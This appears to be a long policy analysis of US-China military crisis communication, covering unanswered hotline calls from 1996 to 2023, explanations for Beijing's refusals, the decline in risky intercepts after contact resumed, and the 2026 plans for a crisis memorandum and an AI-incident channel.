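Washington saw this as exactly the kind of situation the two sides had built the link for. Ryder said in his statement that "lines between our militaries are particularly important in moments like this". Ratner told senators that the refusal was "really dangerous" and that the PLA treated military contact as something to "turn on and off" to express displeasure. Joel Rayburn, a former American envoy for Syria, told Voice of America that Washington had a working line with Russia over Syria from 2015, and that even Iran had agreed on a way for ships to hail each other in the Persian Gulf.

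The arrangements Rayburn cites connect forces operating close to each other, so that an officer can warn of a flight or maneuver before it happens. Austin's request was somewhat different because he wanted to speak to a minister who commanded no forces, about an unmanned balloon, after the only American action was over. Rayburn's comparison is a better argument for the calls between commanders that Aquilino was seeking.

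Washington had also just withheld contact as a signal. Blinken said he stayed home because the balloon had spoiled the conditions for a useful visit, which resembles Tan's complaint about the atmosphere. The Americans can fairly answer that a visit with a long agenda can wait in a way an emergency call cannot, and that Blinken telephoned Wang to tell him he wasn't coming. Still, a Chinese official could easily have concluded that both governments cut contact when they were angry.

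The American reading of the link's purpose is right, since the two ministries had agreed on it for urgent matters and this was one. The refusal did little harm because nobody was hurt, no Chinese ships or aircraft were reported nearby, and both embassies were working. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when Air & Space Forces Magazine asked whether Austin had wanted to discuss the balloon itself or to prevent wider military tension. If he wanted to prevent tension, a short call to say that no further action was coming would have been useful, because Washington could not be sure how the PLA would respond.

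### How long contact stayed closed

Austin was still waiting at the end of February. The Russian news agency Sputnik (2023) reported that he told an American television channel, "Hopefully Minister Wei will schedule that call," and added that Wei knew where to find him. Wei left office in March without calling.

That month Aquilino said publicly that the two PLA generals responsible for the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea would not talk to him. The Washington Times (2023) described this as a refusal, while Semafor reported that they did not reply. By April the Pentagon was complaining about China's lack of interest in talks (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says*). Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, had just met Pelosi's successor, Kevin McCarthy, in the United States, and the PLA had responded with drills that practiced a blockade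 of the island.

Washington had sanctioned the new defense minister, General Li Shangfu, in 2018 over China's purchase of Russian fighters and air defense missiles when he ran the PLA's equipment department. The sanctions did not bar Austin from meeting him, and Austin proposed a meeting in early June at an annual conference of defense ministers in Singapore. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2023) on 30 May that Beijing had declined. A senior American defense official later listed the sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit among the reasons Beijing had given over the years for not talking, according to Military Times (2024).

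Austin told the conference that he was "deeply concerned" by China's unwillingness to work on better ways to manage a crisis. Radio Free Asia's *US Defense Secretary ‘deeply concerned’ about China’s unwillingness to engage* (2023) reported that Beijing replied by accusing the United States of destroying stability in the Taiwan Strait. On 1 August Mara Karlin, an assistant secretary of defense, said the Pentagon had been "trying really hard" to set up channels and that the Chinese "have not been enthusiastic", according to The Washington Times (2023).

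| Level | Last contact before the gap | Next contact | Length of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense ministers | Austin and Wei, November 2022 | Austin and Dong Jun, April 2024 | About 17 months |
| Most senior officers | Milley and Li Zuocheng, July 2022 | CQ Brown and Liu Zhenli, December 2023 | About 17 months |
| Defense policy talks | Cancelled August 2022 | January 2024 | About 17 months after the cancellation |
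| Commanders in the region | None since about September 2021, by Aquilino's account | Samuel Paparo and the Southern Theater commander, September 2024 | About three years |

The freeze began before the balloon, though it is often dated from it. When the balloon appeared, the generals had already been out of touch for seven months, and the policy talks had been stopped for six. The only senior military contact to reopen after Pelosi's visit was between the defense ministers, who met in Cambodia in November 2022, and the balloon closed it again. Newsweek reported that Austin did not speak to a Chinese defense minister after that meeting until he called Dong, who had taken over in December 2023.

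American officials repeatedly asked China to resume military talks during those months, in private and in public, but China kept refusing until Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023.

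## What explains the unanswered calls?

The table compares ten cases between 1996 and 2023.

| Case | Channels available | Who tried to reach whom | Result | First contact | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, missiles near Taiwan | Embassies, visits; no telephone link | No call reported | Officials met at a dinner planned earlier | Within hours | Exercises ended after Taiwan's election |
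| 1999, embassy bombing in Belgrade | Presidential link, embassies | Clinton to Jiang | No conversation for about six days | Clinton's letter, the next day | American apologies and compensation |
| 2001, EP-3 collision | Presidential link, embassies | Ambassador Prueher to the foreign ministry; Bush to Jiang | Prueher: unanswered. Bush: unclear | 12 hours | The letter of regret |
| 2009, *Impeccable* | Defense telephone link, embassies | An American office to the Chinese military | Unanswered, probably on another line | Within about 30 hours | The ship left; an escort and talks followed |
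| 2013, *Cowpens* | Ship's radio, defense telephone link | The two crews | Answered by radio; no call reported | At once | The cruiser stopped and the captains talked |
| 2016, underwater drone | Ship's radio, embassies, defense telephone link | American crew to Chinese crew; Washington to Beijing | Radio request ignored; officials replied | Within about two days | China returned the drone |
| 2018, *Decatur* | Ship's radio, defense telephone link | The two crews | Answered by radio; no call reported | At once | The American ship turned away |
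| 2020–21, fear of an American attack | Defense telephone link | Milley to Li; later the PLA to Milley | Answered in October and January; a call requested for November never happened | No incident to count from | American assurances, then a new president |
| 2022, Pelosi in Taiwan | Defense telephone link, embassies | Austin and Milley to their counterparts | Apparently unanswered | The same night | Exercises ended; talks resumed after the 2023 summit |
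| 2023, balloon | Defense telephone link, embassies | Austin to Wei | Declined | Within six days of the balloon's entry; again about two days after the shootdown | Talks resumed after the 2023 summit |

Published accounts describe calls to Beijing in six of these cases (1999, 2001, 2009, 2020–21, 2022 and 2023). In five of the six, the Americans did not get through, at least at first. The four cases with no reported call to Beijing are useful mainly for comparison.

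Even when a call failed, an embassy or a letter carried some message within about two days. So a good explanation has to account for why Beijing avoided live conversation between senior officials but not all communication.

The results of the 1999 and 2001 calls are uncertain. Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang refused the 1999 call, while Cooper and Stokes, two American analysts, write that the Chinese did not answer it. Michael Green, who worked on Asia in Bush's White House, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang in 2001. Green was speaking 22 years later and did not say which line Bush used or how the Chinese side responded.

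Chinese crisis specialists recommend staying in contact with the other side, so unfamiliarity with crisis management does not explain the unanswered calls. *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (Johnston 2016) found that Chinese specialists had adopted most of the American principles of crisis management. A 2003 study by an institute affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security listed six principles, one of which was to keep communicating with the other side. By 2007, an American and a Chinese think tank had both accepted another list, which advises communicating with the adversary "clearly and constantly". A study from the PLA's National Defense University argues that direct contact between top leaders restrains escalation better than military deterrence or sanctions alone.

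But some of these specialists make an exception. Wang Yong of the National Defense University and a co-author hold that the usual principles stop applying once a crisis threatens China's "core interests", which include its sovereignty and territory. Johnston could not tell whether Chinese leaders thought the advice to communicate early applied to such disputes. Most of the cases in the table involve Taiwan or waters near China, so the exception could cover most of them.

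### Waiting for the leadership

Passey states the argument about hierarchy most bluntly: "without Party authorization, no one will ever answer the phone." Victor Cha of CSIS told The Christian Science Monitor that officials also fear blame for mistakes, and that nobody wants to take bad news to the top.

According to Johnston, Chinese specialists widely agreed before 2013 that the same system was too slow, partly because Deng Xiaoping's successors sought consensus before acting. In 2000 the party created a small group on national security to speed up decisions, but the specialists were disappointed with it. Officials sent problems to the top without worked-out options, so the leaders had to debate what was at stake and how far to trust the reports before choosing a response. The foreign ministry lacked the rank to coordinate the military, and the Central Military Commission would not take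 direction from the civilian government.

This explanation fits 2001 very well. Five conflicting reports had gone up from Hainan, and the foreign ministry summoned Prueher only once it had instructions. The explanation may also fit 2009, when military officials spoke roughly a day after the unanswered call, and it could explain part of the delay in 1999.

Indecision doesn't explain the unanswered calls in 2022. The PLA announced its exercises about 40 minutes after Pelosi landed, so the leadership had made its main decisions before Washington called. In 2023 the Chinese defense ministry formally refused a call and gave a reason, so someone had decided. Indecision also can't explain why the two defense ministers went about 17 months without speaking.

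The hierarchy also changed in 2013, when the party set up a National Security Committee under its general secretary, Xi, who outranks everyone else in the system. If the search for consensus had been the main obstacle, calls should have become easier after that, but the longest gap in military contact came under Xi. Passey thinks Xi's more rigid system made the problem worse. That could explain a duty officer being afraid to pick up, but not a refusal that the ministry defended in public.

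### Refusal as a message

Another view is that Beijing stays silent deliberately, to send a message. According to Johnston, Wang Yong writes that suspending diplomatic ties can sometimes be a useful tool in a crisis. Johnston also thought that after a collision close to China, Beijing might wait for the other side to start high-level contact, on the grounds that foreign forces should not have been there. He found Chinese experts divided on this.

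The clearest support comes from 2022 and 2023. In 2022 Beijing published a list of the talks it was cancelling but left out the most senior links. In 2023 it said the shootdown had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation. It had also suspended military contacts after the 1999 bombing.

Anyone can call a silence a message after the event, so a better test of this explanation is whether Beijing told anyone what the silence meant. In 2009 it did not, and the unanswered call may only have reached an empty office. In 2001 China's foreign ministry summoned the US ambassador that same evening, which would be odd if Beijing meant its silence as a message. Even in 2023 the Pentagon revealed the refusal first, and Beijing explained it two days later. Beijing was willing to defend that refusal, but it does not seem to have planned it as a public gesture.

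Some Chinese writers dislike the practice of cutting off contact during disputes. In a 2011 article, published in English by CSIS as *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, the prominent security analyst Zhang Tuosheng warned that countries should not be quick to respond to a disagreement by stopping cooperation on major matters. He addressed this to governments in general, but China had by then suspended military contacts with the United States several times.

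### Seatbelts for speeders

Freeman and McFarland take their title from the idea that a safety device can encourage risky driving. If American commanders know that a phone call can keep an incident from escalating, flying close to China is less risky for them. On this view, Beijing would rather leave them worried. Green said the Chinese do not want to "make it easy for us to do what we are already doing", meaning patrols over the South China Sea.

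Hu Bo, who directs a center for maritime strategy at Peking University, describes the same disagreement from the Chinese side in *Current Mechanisms for China-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2022). He reports that at meetings under the maritime consultative agreement, the Americans want to discuss operational safety, while the Chinese also want to discuss sovereignty and national security. General Ma Xiaotian took the same position after the *Impeccable* incident. The two sides have disagreed about this since the meetings began, but Hu thinks both have become less willing to compromise.

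The argument explains Beijing's attitude to agreements well, but it is less good at predicting which calls Beijing will take. In 2013 and 2018, Chinese crews talked by radio to American ships whose presence they opposed. In 1999 and 2023, there was no American patrol near China to encourage, since the bombs fell on Belgrade and the balloon came down off South Carolina. Beijing also signed the agreements of 1998, 2008 and 2014, though their voluntary terms meant that signing committed it to little.

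China's refusal to talk has not obviously made the United States more cautious. It kept flying reconnaissance missions after Beijing cut off military talks in August 2022, and a Chinese fighter came within 20 feet of one of those flights that December. Chinese leaders may still believe that a working hotline would make the Americans bolder, but there is little evidence for this, since the Americans behaved much the same without one.

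### What counts as a crisis

Washington and Beijing may also disagree about whether there is an emergency. Zhang Tuosheng defines a crisis as involving a threat to major interests, time pressure and a serious danger of military conflict. He calls sudden events with limited consequences "quasi-crises" and says they usually do not lead to fighting. Johnston gives the EP-3 collision as an example. He also notes that an international crisis database with data up to 2007 lists the Taiwan Strait in 1995–96 as China's last crisis. By that count, neither the embassy bombing nor the collision was a crisis.

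The United States and China once differed over terminology. Zhou Bo's *US and China should learn from the Cold War* describes the first meeting of the crisis communications working group, in October 2020, as unusual because the two sides discussed "crisis" instead of "accidents" for the first time. An article in China-US Focus still urged them to agree on a definition of crisis management.

Freeman and McFarland base their version on the contrast between 2020, when Beijing feared an attack, and 2023, when nobody there seems to have thought a balloon would start a war. Kevin Chen of RSIS, a Singapore think tank, writes that Beijing did not answer the first American questions about the balloon and then shared information slowly, apparently because it did not think the matter was serious. The 2016 drone incident also fits, since it was a small matter that officials settled without any known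 call between ministers.

The 2022 case doesn't fit this explanation. China was firing ballistic missiles around Taiwan, which is a crisis by any definition, yet its generals did not return American calls. The 1999 embassy bombing also mattered enormously in Beijing, and Jiang still waited several days before speaking to Clinton. Zhang Tuosheng himself considers a "quasi-crisis" dangerous. He warns that the danger of fighting rises sharply if one side misjudges what kind of event it is dealing with, because there is so little time.

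Perhaps whether a call is answered depends on which side is worried about what the other will do next. In August 2022 the PLA was making the threats and knew its own plans, so the Americans wanted reassurance and Beijing did not need any. In October 2020 Beijing was the side that wanted reassurance. This explanation also fits the Chinese literature on crisis management. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, Amanda Hsiao points out that for Zhang Tuosheng, and for Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University, good crisis management can include escalation. Both considered the 1996 missile tests a success. Chinese writers call the aim "fighting without breaking", which means competing hard while avoiding a military conflict. A government that is deliberately raising tension has little reason to take a call meant to lower it.

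### What the weaker side gains from uncertainty

Many Chinese specialists assume that China is weaker than the United States. According to Johnston, they conclude that the weaker side should show resolve and reveal less, so that the stronger side overestimates its opponent's capabilities and acts more cautiously. Some also think that a weaker state should feel less bound by the principles of crisis management because it needs more room to maneuver.

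Freeman and McFarland summarize related arguments by Hu Bo and by Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Tsinghua University. Hu argues that China can't be as open as the United States in building crisis mechanisms because the two are not militarily balanced, as the United States and the Soviet Union were. In the abstract of another article, *Systemic obstacles and possible solutions to crisis management* (2022), Hu also describes the US–Soviet rivalry as not comparable to the US–China one. Wu argues that Beijing prioritizes building up its ability to retaliate over reassurance and prefers a high level of secrecy. He is writing mainly about nuclear arms control, so his argument applies only indirectly to telephone calls.

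American observers disagree about how far this goes. Green believes the Chinese "want us to be anxious and nervous". Cha, in the same article, doubts that they are trying to be unpredictable as a deterrent.

Beijing has reassured Washington in some crises, which it should not have done if uncertainty were its main aim. In 1996 it announced its missile zones in advance and told the Americans through several channels that it would not attack Taiwan. In 2020 PLA officers told the Pentagon what they were afraid of, which a state trying to hide its weakness would not do. A Chinese study that Johnston cites may partly explain this. It advises leaders to conceal their intentions in general, but to correct an adversary's mistake if the mistake is hurting China. A mistaken American belief that China is about to invade would fit that exception.

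The explanation is plausible for 2022, although silence gained China little because the Pentagon had predicted the exercises. In 2023 Beijing had already given its account of the balloon in public, so refusing the call concealed little. The explanation also fits the timing poorly. China was much stronger in 2022 than in 2001, yet its generals stayed silent for longer. Chinese leaders might still have seen themselves as the weaker party, but growing strength has not made them more willing to answer.

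### Calling the wrong person

In 2023 Austin asked to speak with China's defense minister, who commands no forces. Hu describes meetings between the two ministers as often ceremonial and says the defense telephone link represents "form over substance". He expects the link to become more important as military competition grows. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on more than 15 years of simulations with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers, recommends regular links between operational military units.

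These are good reasons to expect little from a call between ministers, but not for Beijing to refuse one, since a minister who can promise nothing can listen without much risk. Calls to other kinds of official also failed. Clinton and Bush tried to reach Jiang, China's top leader. In 2022 Milley tried to reach his normal counterpart, with whom he had spoken less than a month earlier. Admiral Aquilino spent a year and a half asking to speak to the theater commanders, who did command forces. Esper, however, got through to the same Wei in August 2020.

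Beijing had also insisted on the minister as Austin's counterpart before it declined the call.

The choice of counterpart matters more for what happens after the two sides connect. PLA officers could return the drone in 2016 because a Chinese navy ship had taken it. In 2001 the foreign ministry promised access to the EP-3's crew, but the officers holding the crew turned the Americans away.

### What the Americans had just done

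Chinese critics see a contradiction in American behavior. In 2021 Zhang Tuosheng wrote that the US military kept proposing crisis communication while the US government applied close to maximum pressure on China. His example was a 2020 speech in which Esper criticized China and also said he hoped to visit Beijing to set up a crisis communication system.

Wu Xinbo of Fudan University studied past crises during a fellowship at the U.S. Institute of Peace. His report for the institute, *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, finds that the 2001 collision did less harm than the way both governments handled it. It blames the three American destroyers in the South China Sea, Bush's strongly worded public statement, and China's delay in releasing the crew.

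A narrower suspicion is that Americans call so that they can say they called. The failed calls of 2022 and 2023 soon became public, but only after they had failed, so the publicity can't have caused the failures. At most, Beijing may have left the calls unanswered because it expected publicity.

General American pressure predicts refusals poorly. Relations were very bad in the second half of 2020, but Esper's call that August lasted 90 minutes. The PLA asked for the January 2021 call weeks after the American command in the Pacific had publicly embarrassed it over a missed meeting. In early 2001, relations had been improving, but Bush could not reach Jiang.

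The Americans' most recent actions matter more than their general behavior. The calls of 1999 and 2023 followed an American use of force, and those of 2022 followed a visit that Beijing considered a violation of its sovereignty. Johnston found that Beijing prefers the other side to accept responsibility before China acts to calm a crisis. That preference explains 2023, when Austin was not offering to accept responsibility. It explains 1999 less well, because Clinton had called the bombing a tragic mistake within a day and wanted to apologize. Jiang may have wanted a fuller apology, time for public anger in China to pass, or agreement among the other leaders, but the published record does not show which.

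### How much ten cases can show

Ten cases are too few to separate seven explanations, especially when several apply at once. In 2023, for example, Beijing objected to the shootdown, did not regard the balloon as a military emergency, and could expect the Pentagon to publicize any call. We cannot tell whether Beijing would have answered if any one of these causes had been absent.

The list also depends on what counts as a crisis. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major political-military crises between the two countries since 1949, starting with the Korean War, so most of the cases here would not qualify as major crises. China had three presidents over the period, and the PLA changed a great deal under them. The list probably also omits some answered calls that stayed private.

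The evidence is weakest on Chinese motives. The archives are closed, and almost every account of a failed call comes from an American. The Chinese authors are mostly scholars outside the chain of command. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University, writing with Hsiao and colleagues, asks how confident anyone can be that senior PLA officers share these scholars' outlook. Zhang Tuosheng has for years recommended more hotlines, but we can infer little from that about what Wei or Li Zuocheng thought when an American request arrived.

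### The combination that fits best

No single explanation covers all ten cases, but two conditions together cover most of those in which someone called. Beijing has talked when it feared an American attack and the caller could reassure it. It has refused or ignored calls when answering might have looked like accepting blame, or accepting an American act it was publicly condemning. Of the other explanations, the hierarchy accounts for the first hours or days of silence, and the seatbelt argument explains Beijing's lack of interest in improving the links.

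The best comparison is between two crises in 1999, when Clinton and Jiang were both in office. In May, Jiang did not speak to Clinton for about six days after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In July, about nine days after the Taiwanese president's "special state-to-state" remark, Clinton called Jiang to say that American policy had not changed. None of the published accounts mentions difficulty getting through. The July call gave Beijing something it wanted and implied nothing about blame.

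China has also accepted calls when neither side feared an attack. In 1998, according to RSIS, Clinton used the presidential link to ask Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. In 2008 an American admiral and a Chinese general used the defense link to arrange earthquake relief flights. Both times the two sides had a common purpose, and accepting the call did not weaken any Chinese position. So the absence of blame may be the more general condition for answering, and fear may be what makes Beijing request a call itself, as it did in December 2020.

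Two cases fit this explanation poorly. In 2001, the first twelve hours look more like confusion than a judgment about blame, since Beijing did not yet have a consistent account of what had happened. Too little is known about the unanswered call in 2009 to draw a firm conclusion.

Milley requested a call for 18 November 2020 but never got one. This is harder to explain, because China was apparently still afraid and he was offering the same kind of reassurance as in October. Trump had dismissed Esper nine days earlier, and the PLA may have doubted that anyone in the Pentagon could still speak for the president. The PLA may also have had an ordinary scheduling problem. It requested a call itself six weeks later.

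## Did encounters become safer once contact was restored?

Chinese pilots flew dangerously close to American aircraft less often after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to resume military contact. But the last serious case that American officials reported came about three weeks before the two presidents met, and almost two months before the first call between the two countries' top generals. The restored channels may have helped keep encounters safe, but they can't have started the improvement.

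### More than 180 intercepts in two years

Air forces routinely intercept foreign aircraft, flying up to them to identify or escort them. Officials stressed in June 2023 that the vast majority of intercepts are safe, including many between American and Chinese forces, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Leaders See Increase in Risky Chinese Intercepts*.

The Pentagon separately counts intercepts that it considers "coercive and risky". The Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR FACT SHEET* (2023) lists more than 180 against American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, or seven or eight a month. That was more than in the whole previous decade. The U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific* reports about 100 such incidents between the PLA and American allies and partners.

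On 17 October 2023 the Pentagon released photographs and videos of some of the intercepts. A week later a Chinese fighter came within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea. It was night and visibility was poor, according to Pacific Air Forces' *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea*.

The two-year count starts almost a year before Beijing cancelled talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so it does not match the freeze in military contact. In that first year, the defense ministers and the top generals were still talking. Assistant Secretary of Defense Ely Ratner was already complaining publicly about the intercepts in 2021 and 2022. The rise in intercepts therefore began while several channels were open.

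### What American officials reported afterwards

Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the Pacific, told reporters in Tokyo in December 2023 that he had seen no close intercepts or dangerous acts at sea since Biden and Xi met, according to Bloomberg's *US Says China Curbs ‘Dangerous’ Military Acts After Xi Met Biden* (2023). Two defense officials said soon afterwards that there had been no major incident since the B-52 case on 24 October, according to CNN's *China’s unsafe interceptions of US military aircraft have dropped off*.

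Two quiet months are weak evidence that encounters became safer, and how weak depends on what officials were counting. At the earlier rate, the Pentagon would have expected about 15 risky intercepts in that time, so a complete stop would be striking. But officials had not called most of the 180 intercepts "unsafe", a term they kept for the most egregious cases, according to Tegna. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion* notes that the Pentagon described only 15 of them in detail. If "major" incidents were about as common as those 15, there would be more than a one-in-four chance of two months without one even if nothing had changed.

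Better evidence came in December 2024, when the Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) stated that the PLA had made fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023 than in the previous two years. Ratner called the decline "substantial" at the report's launch (CSIS, *A Discussion on the Defense Department’s 2024 China Military Power Report*, 2024). A decline that lasted a year is unlikely to be due to chance. But the Pentagon gave no new number when it announced the decline, so outsiders can't tell how far the rate fell or whether it returned to the level before 2021.

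American allies did not see the same improvement. The Pentagon reported that unsafe maneuvers near allied forces continued, and Ratner described "really intensive coercion" against allies and partners, particularly the Philippines. In April 2026, General Adams told Congress in testimony on defense intelligence that unsafe Chinese actions in the air and at sea had continued. The Washington Times (2026) cites two incidents, neither involving American forces: a Chinese ship pointed a laser at a German military aircraft in the Gulf of Aden, and flares were released near an Australian patrol plane.

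### Contact came back in stages

| Date | Contact | Level |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to resume military contact | Presidents |
| December 2023 | Generals CQ Brown and Liu Zhenli talk | Top generals |
| January 2024 | Defense policy talks in Washington | Working level |
| April 2024 | Maritime safety talks in Honolulu, the first since December 2021 | Working level |
| April and May 2024 | Austin and Admiral Dong Jun talk by video, then meet in Singapore | Ministers |
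| September 2024 | Admiral Samuel Paparo and General Wu Yanan talk by video | Regional commanders |
| October 2024 | Crisis communications working group meets for the second time | Working level |
| November 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Dong agree to set up military channels | Ministers |
| About 1 September 2026 | Paparo and General Yang Zhibin meet in Canada | Regional commanders |
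| 26 September 2026 | The two governments announce the planned memorandum | Presidents |
| 2–3 November 2026 | Crisis communications working group meets for the fourth time | Working level |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Maritime safety talks in Shanghai | Working level |

Paparo's call with Wu, who headed the PLA's Southern Theater Command, went over the defense telephone link, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). This was a rare confirmed use of the link by officers who command forces in the same waters. Paparo complained about "unsafe interactions with US allies" and urged the PLA to reconsider its tactics in the South China Sea, according to The Standard's *US warns of dangerous moves in PLA talk*. The American examples from April 2026 suggest he did not persuade the PLA.

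The two defense establishments also started a group on terms and translations in June 2024. Michael Chase, then the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, said it was meant to help each side understand what the other was trying to convey. That is useful because the two governments have disagreed about what counts as a crisis.

Senior contact broke down again within a year. In November 2024 the PLA turned down a meeting with Austin, and late that year Brown's request for a call also failed. The Pentagon's annual report describes that request as "denied" in one paragraph and "ignored" in another, so it is unclear whether it was declined or went unanswered. Chase said Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans that the atmosphere had to be conducive to senior exchanges. Beijing had given almost the same reason for refusing Austin's call after the balloon shootdown.

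Lower-level talks continued in November 2024, the month the PLA refused to let Dong meet Austin. Officers from both sides held a working group and a higher-level session under the maritime consultative agreement. Chase said Beijing was less likely to cancel or refuse such meetings.

Hegseth and Dong reached their agreement in November 2025 after a meeting in Malaysia and a phone call. Hegseth said the channels were meant to "deconflict and deescalate any problems", according to Samaa TV. By July 2026 Alvaro Smith, who held Chase's old post, was calling communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years", Robson reported. Smith was speaking at the Chinese embassy's celebration of the PLA's anniversary, which gave him a reason to be positive.

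### Why did the intercepts fall?

Ratner credited publicity combined with "very senior level diplomacy". Both explanations have some merit. The Pentagon's videos made it harder for Beijing to deny what its pilots were doing, and the maritime talks let American officers raise particular cases. But the B-52 incident came a week after the videos, and the maritime talks did not resume until April 2024, more than five months after the incident. Of the senior diplomacy, preparation for the presidents' meeting fits the timing best, and it did not depend on the military channels.

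A decision by China's leaders to lower tension with Washington is a better explanation for the drop in intercepts than the restored calls. Ratner had called the intercepts a "centralized campaign" to force a change in American operations, which suggests that China's leaders could also end them. CNN's reporters likewise wrote that Beijing appeared to have stopped directing its military to disrupt American flights. On this view, the same decision reduced the intercepts and allowed the calls to resume, so neither change caused the other.

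China's treatment of US allies supports the same conclusion. If Chinese pilots had learned safer habits from the talks, they would presumably have flown more safely around Australian aircraft too. The rules of behavior apply only between China and the United States, so a pilot could follow them strictly and still harass an Australian crew. But the maneuvers are dangerous whoever is in the other plane, and the PLA evidently knew which aircraft to leave alone.

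Chinese flights near Taiwan suggest that Beijing adjusts its air activity for political reasons, though the parallel is rough because these flights are not intercepts of American aircraft. In January and February 2026, when President Donald Trump was planning a visit to China, flights around the island fell by about 42 percent from a year earlier. The Washington Times (2026) mentions the purge of senior PLA officers as another possible cause of that decline. When Trump visited in May, the flights paused around the summit, between two surges, while Chinese warships stayed at their usual strength, according to Taiwan Security Monitor (2026). The PLA then ended May with its highest air activity of the year.

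American forces may also have flown less, which would reduce the number of intercepts even if Chinese pilots behaved as before. Ratner did not mention fewer flights when he explained the decline, but the Pentagon did not publish the number of American flights with its figures, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate of intercepts per flight. The PLA was not flying less overall. Its aircraft entered Taiwan's air defense zone 3,764 times in 2025, a record year for its activity around the island, according to CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*.

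Fourth, American officials may have changed what they counted or publicized. Responsible Statecraft's skeptical article *The US is making a very big deal over Chinese 'interceptions'. Why?* called the October 2023 release an odd way to "make nice" before a summit. After the summit, the administration had a reason to report good news. But it kept criticizing Beijing over Taiwan and the Philippines, and two named officials described the decline in public, so the administration probably did not invent the decline.

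The lack of public American complaints since Trump returned to office in 2025 is weaker evidence of safe flying than the statements of 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 the PLA held live-fire drills around Taiwan, including what it described as practice "decapitation" strikes. Japan and Australia expressed concern, but the Pentagon and Indo-Pacific Command made no comment, according to The Washington Times (2025). Officials who did not comment on an exercise of that size might also not report a fighter that flies too close.

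The late 2024 breakdown is a small test of whether calls between senior officials were restraining pilots. On 18 December, after the PLA had refused to let Dong meet Austin, Ratner still described a substantial decline in risky intercepts. The short loss of senior contact does not seem to have brought the old behavior back, though this evidence is rough because Ratner gave no monthly figures and the maritime talks had continued.

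### The unsigned memorandum

In September 2026 the two governments announced the planned memorandum on crisis communication alongside the channel for AI incidents. The Chinese statement was one page long and had few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the agreed steps as an attempt to make the relationship depend less on the two presidents.

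As of early December, there is no public sign that anyone has signed the memorandum. In mid-November, according to Церковный, the two sides were trying to reach agreement before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. The next day, China Military Online reported on the maritime talks in Shanghai without mentioning a memorandum.

The report that disagreement inside the US administration caused the delay is secondhand and relies on unnamed sources, but it is plausible. After Trump's visit to China in May, The Star's *Trump’s China thaw faces resistance from Congress and his own administration* (2026) described how he had departed from his officials' harder line by welcoming Chinese students and Chinese-linked purchases of American farmland, and earlier by suggesting that Chinese carmakers be let into the American market. Those disputes were about trade and spying, so they do not show who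 might object to a military memorandum, or why.

Asked on 13 November about reports that Hegseth and Paparo might soon visit China, Chen Xi, a defense spokesman in Beijing, neither confirmed nor denied them in the remarks Xinhua published. A visit by Hegseth would be an obvious occasion for a signing.

Signing the new text may not change much. It would matter if it gave each side less than a day to reply to a proposed call, or let a duty officer take a call without waiting for permission, but neither government has published a draft. According to CSIS's *Don't Blink*, the American analyst Michael Swaine has pointed out that governments have adopted few of the many ideas for managing crises that unofficial talks have produced.

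### Has a real crisis tested the channels?

Published accounts of 2024 to 2026 describe no collision or shooting between American and Chinese forces, so neither side has had to use the restored channels in the kind of emergency they are meant for. Two Chinese operations came closest to such an emergency.

In December 2024 the PLA sent ships from three theater commands into the waters around Taiwan and said nothing about it. When a reporter asked what the operation meant, Chase replied that Beijing would have to explain it if it wanted people to understand, and that otherwise the Pentagon would "develop our own conclusions". The two militaries had been talking again for a year, but the Americans still had to guess the operation's purpose. Brown's failed call came at about the same time, but the Pentagon has not said what he wanted to discuss.

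The drills of December 2025 came less than two months after Hegseth and Dong agreed to set up channels. It is not publicly known whether either side used one during the drills. The Pentagon may have stayed silent because officials had received a private explanation, or just because they did not want to spoil relations before Trump's visit.

The new contacts have lasted so far, but Washington has also avoided some of the actions over Taiwan that led Beijing to cut contact in 2008 and 2022. According to Taiwan Security Monitor, the United States paused arms deliveries to Taiwan in the spring of 2026, and Trump's planned call with its president, Lai Ching-te, was postponed. At the embassy event in July, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, listed Taiwan first among four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge.

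## What have the two governments agreed for AI incidents?

Besides the planned military memorandum, Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Each government's text describes the channel in a single sentence. As of early December, neither government has published any rules for it or announced that it is working.

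### Two texts and two names

The White House published the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
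|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

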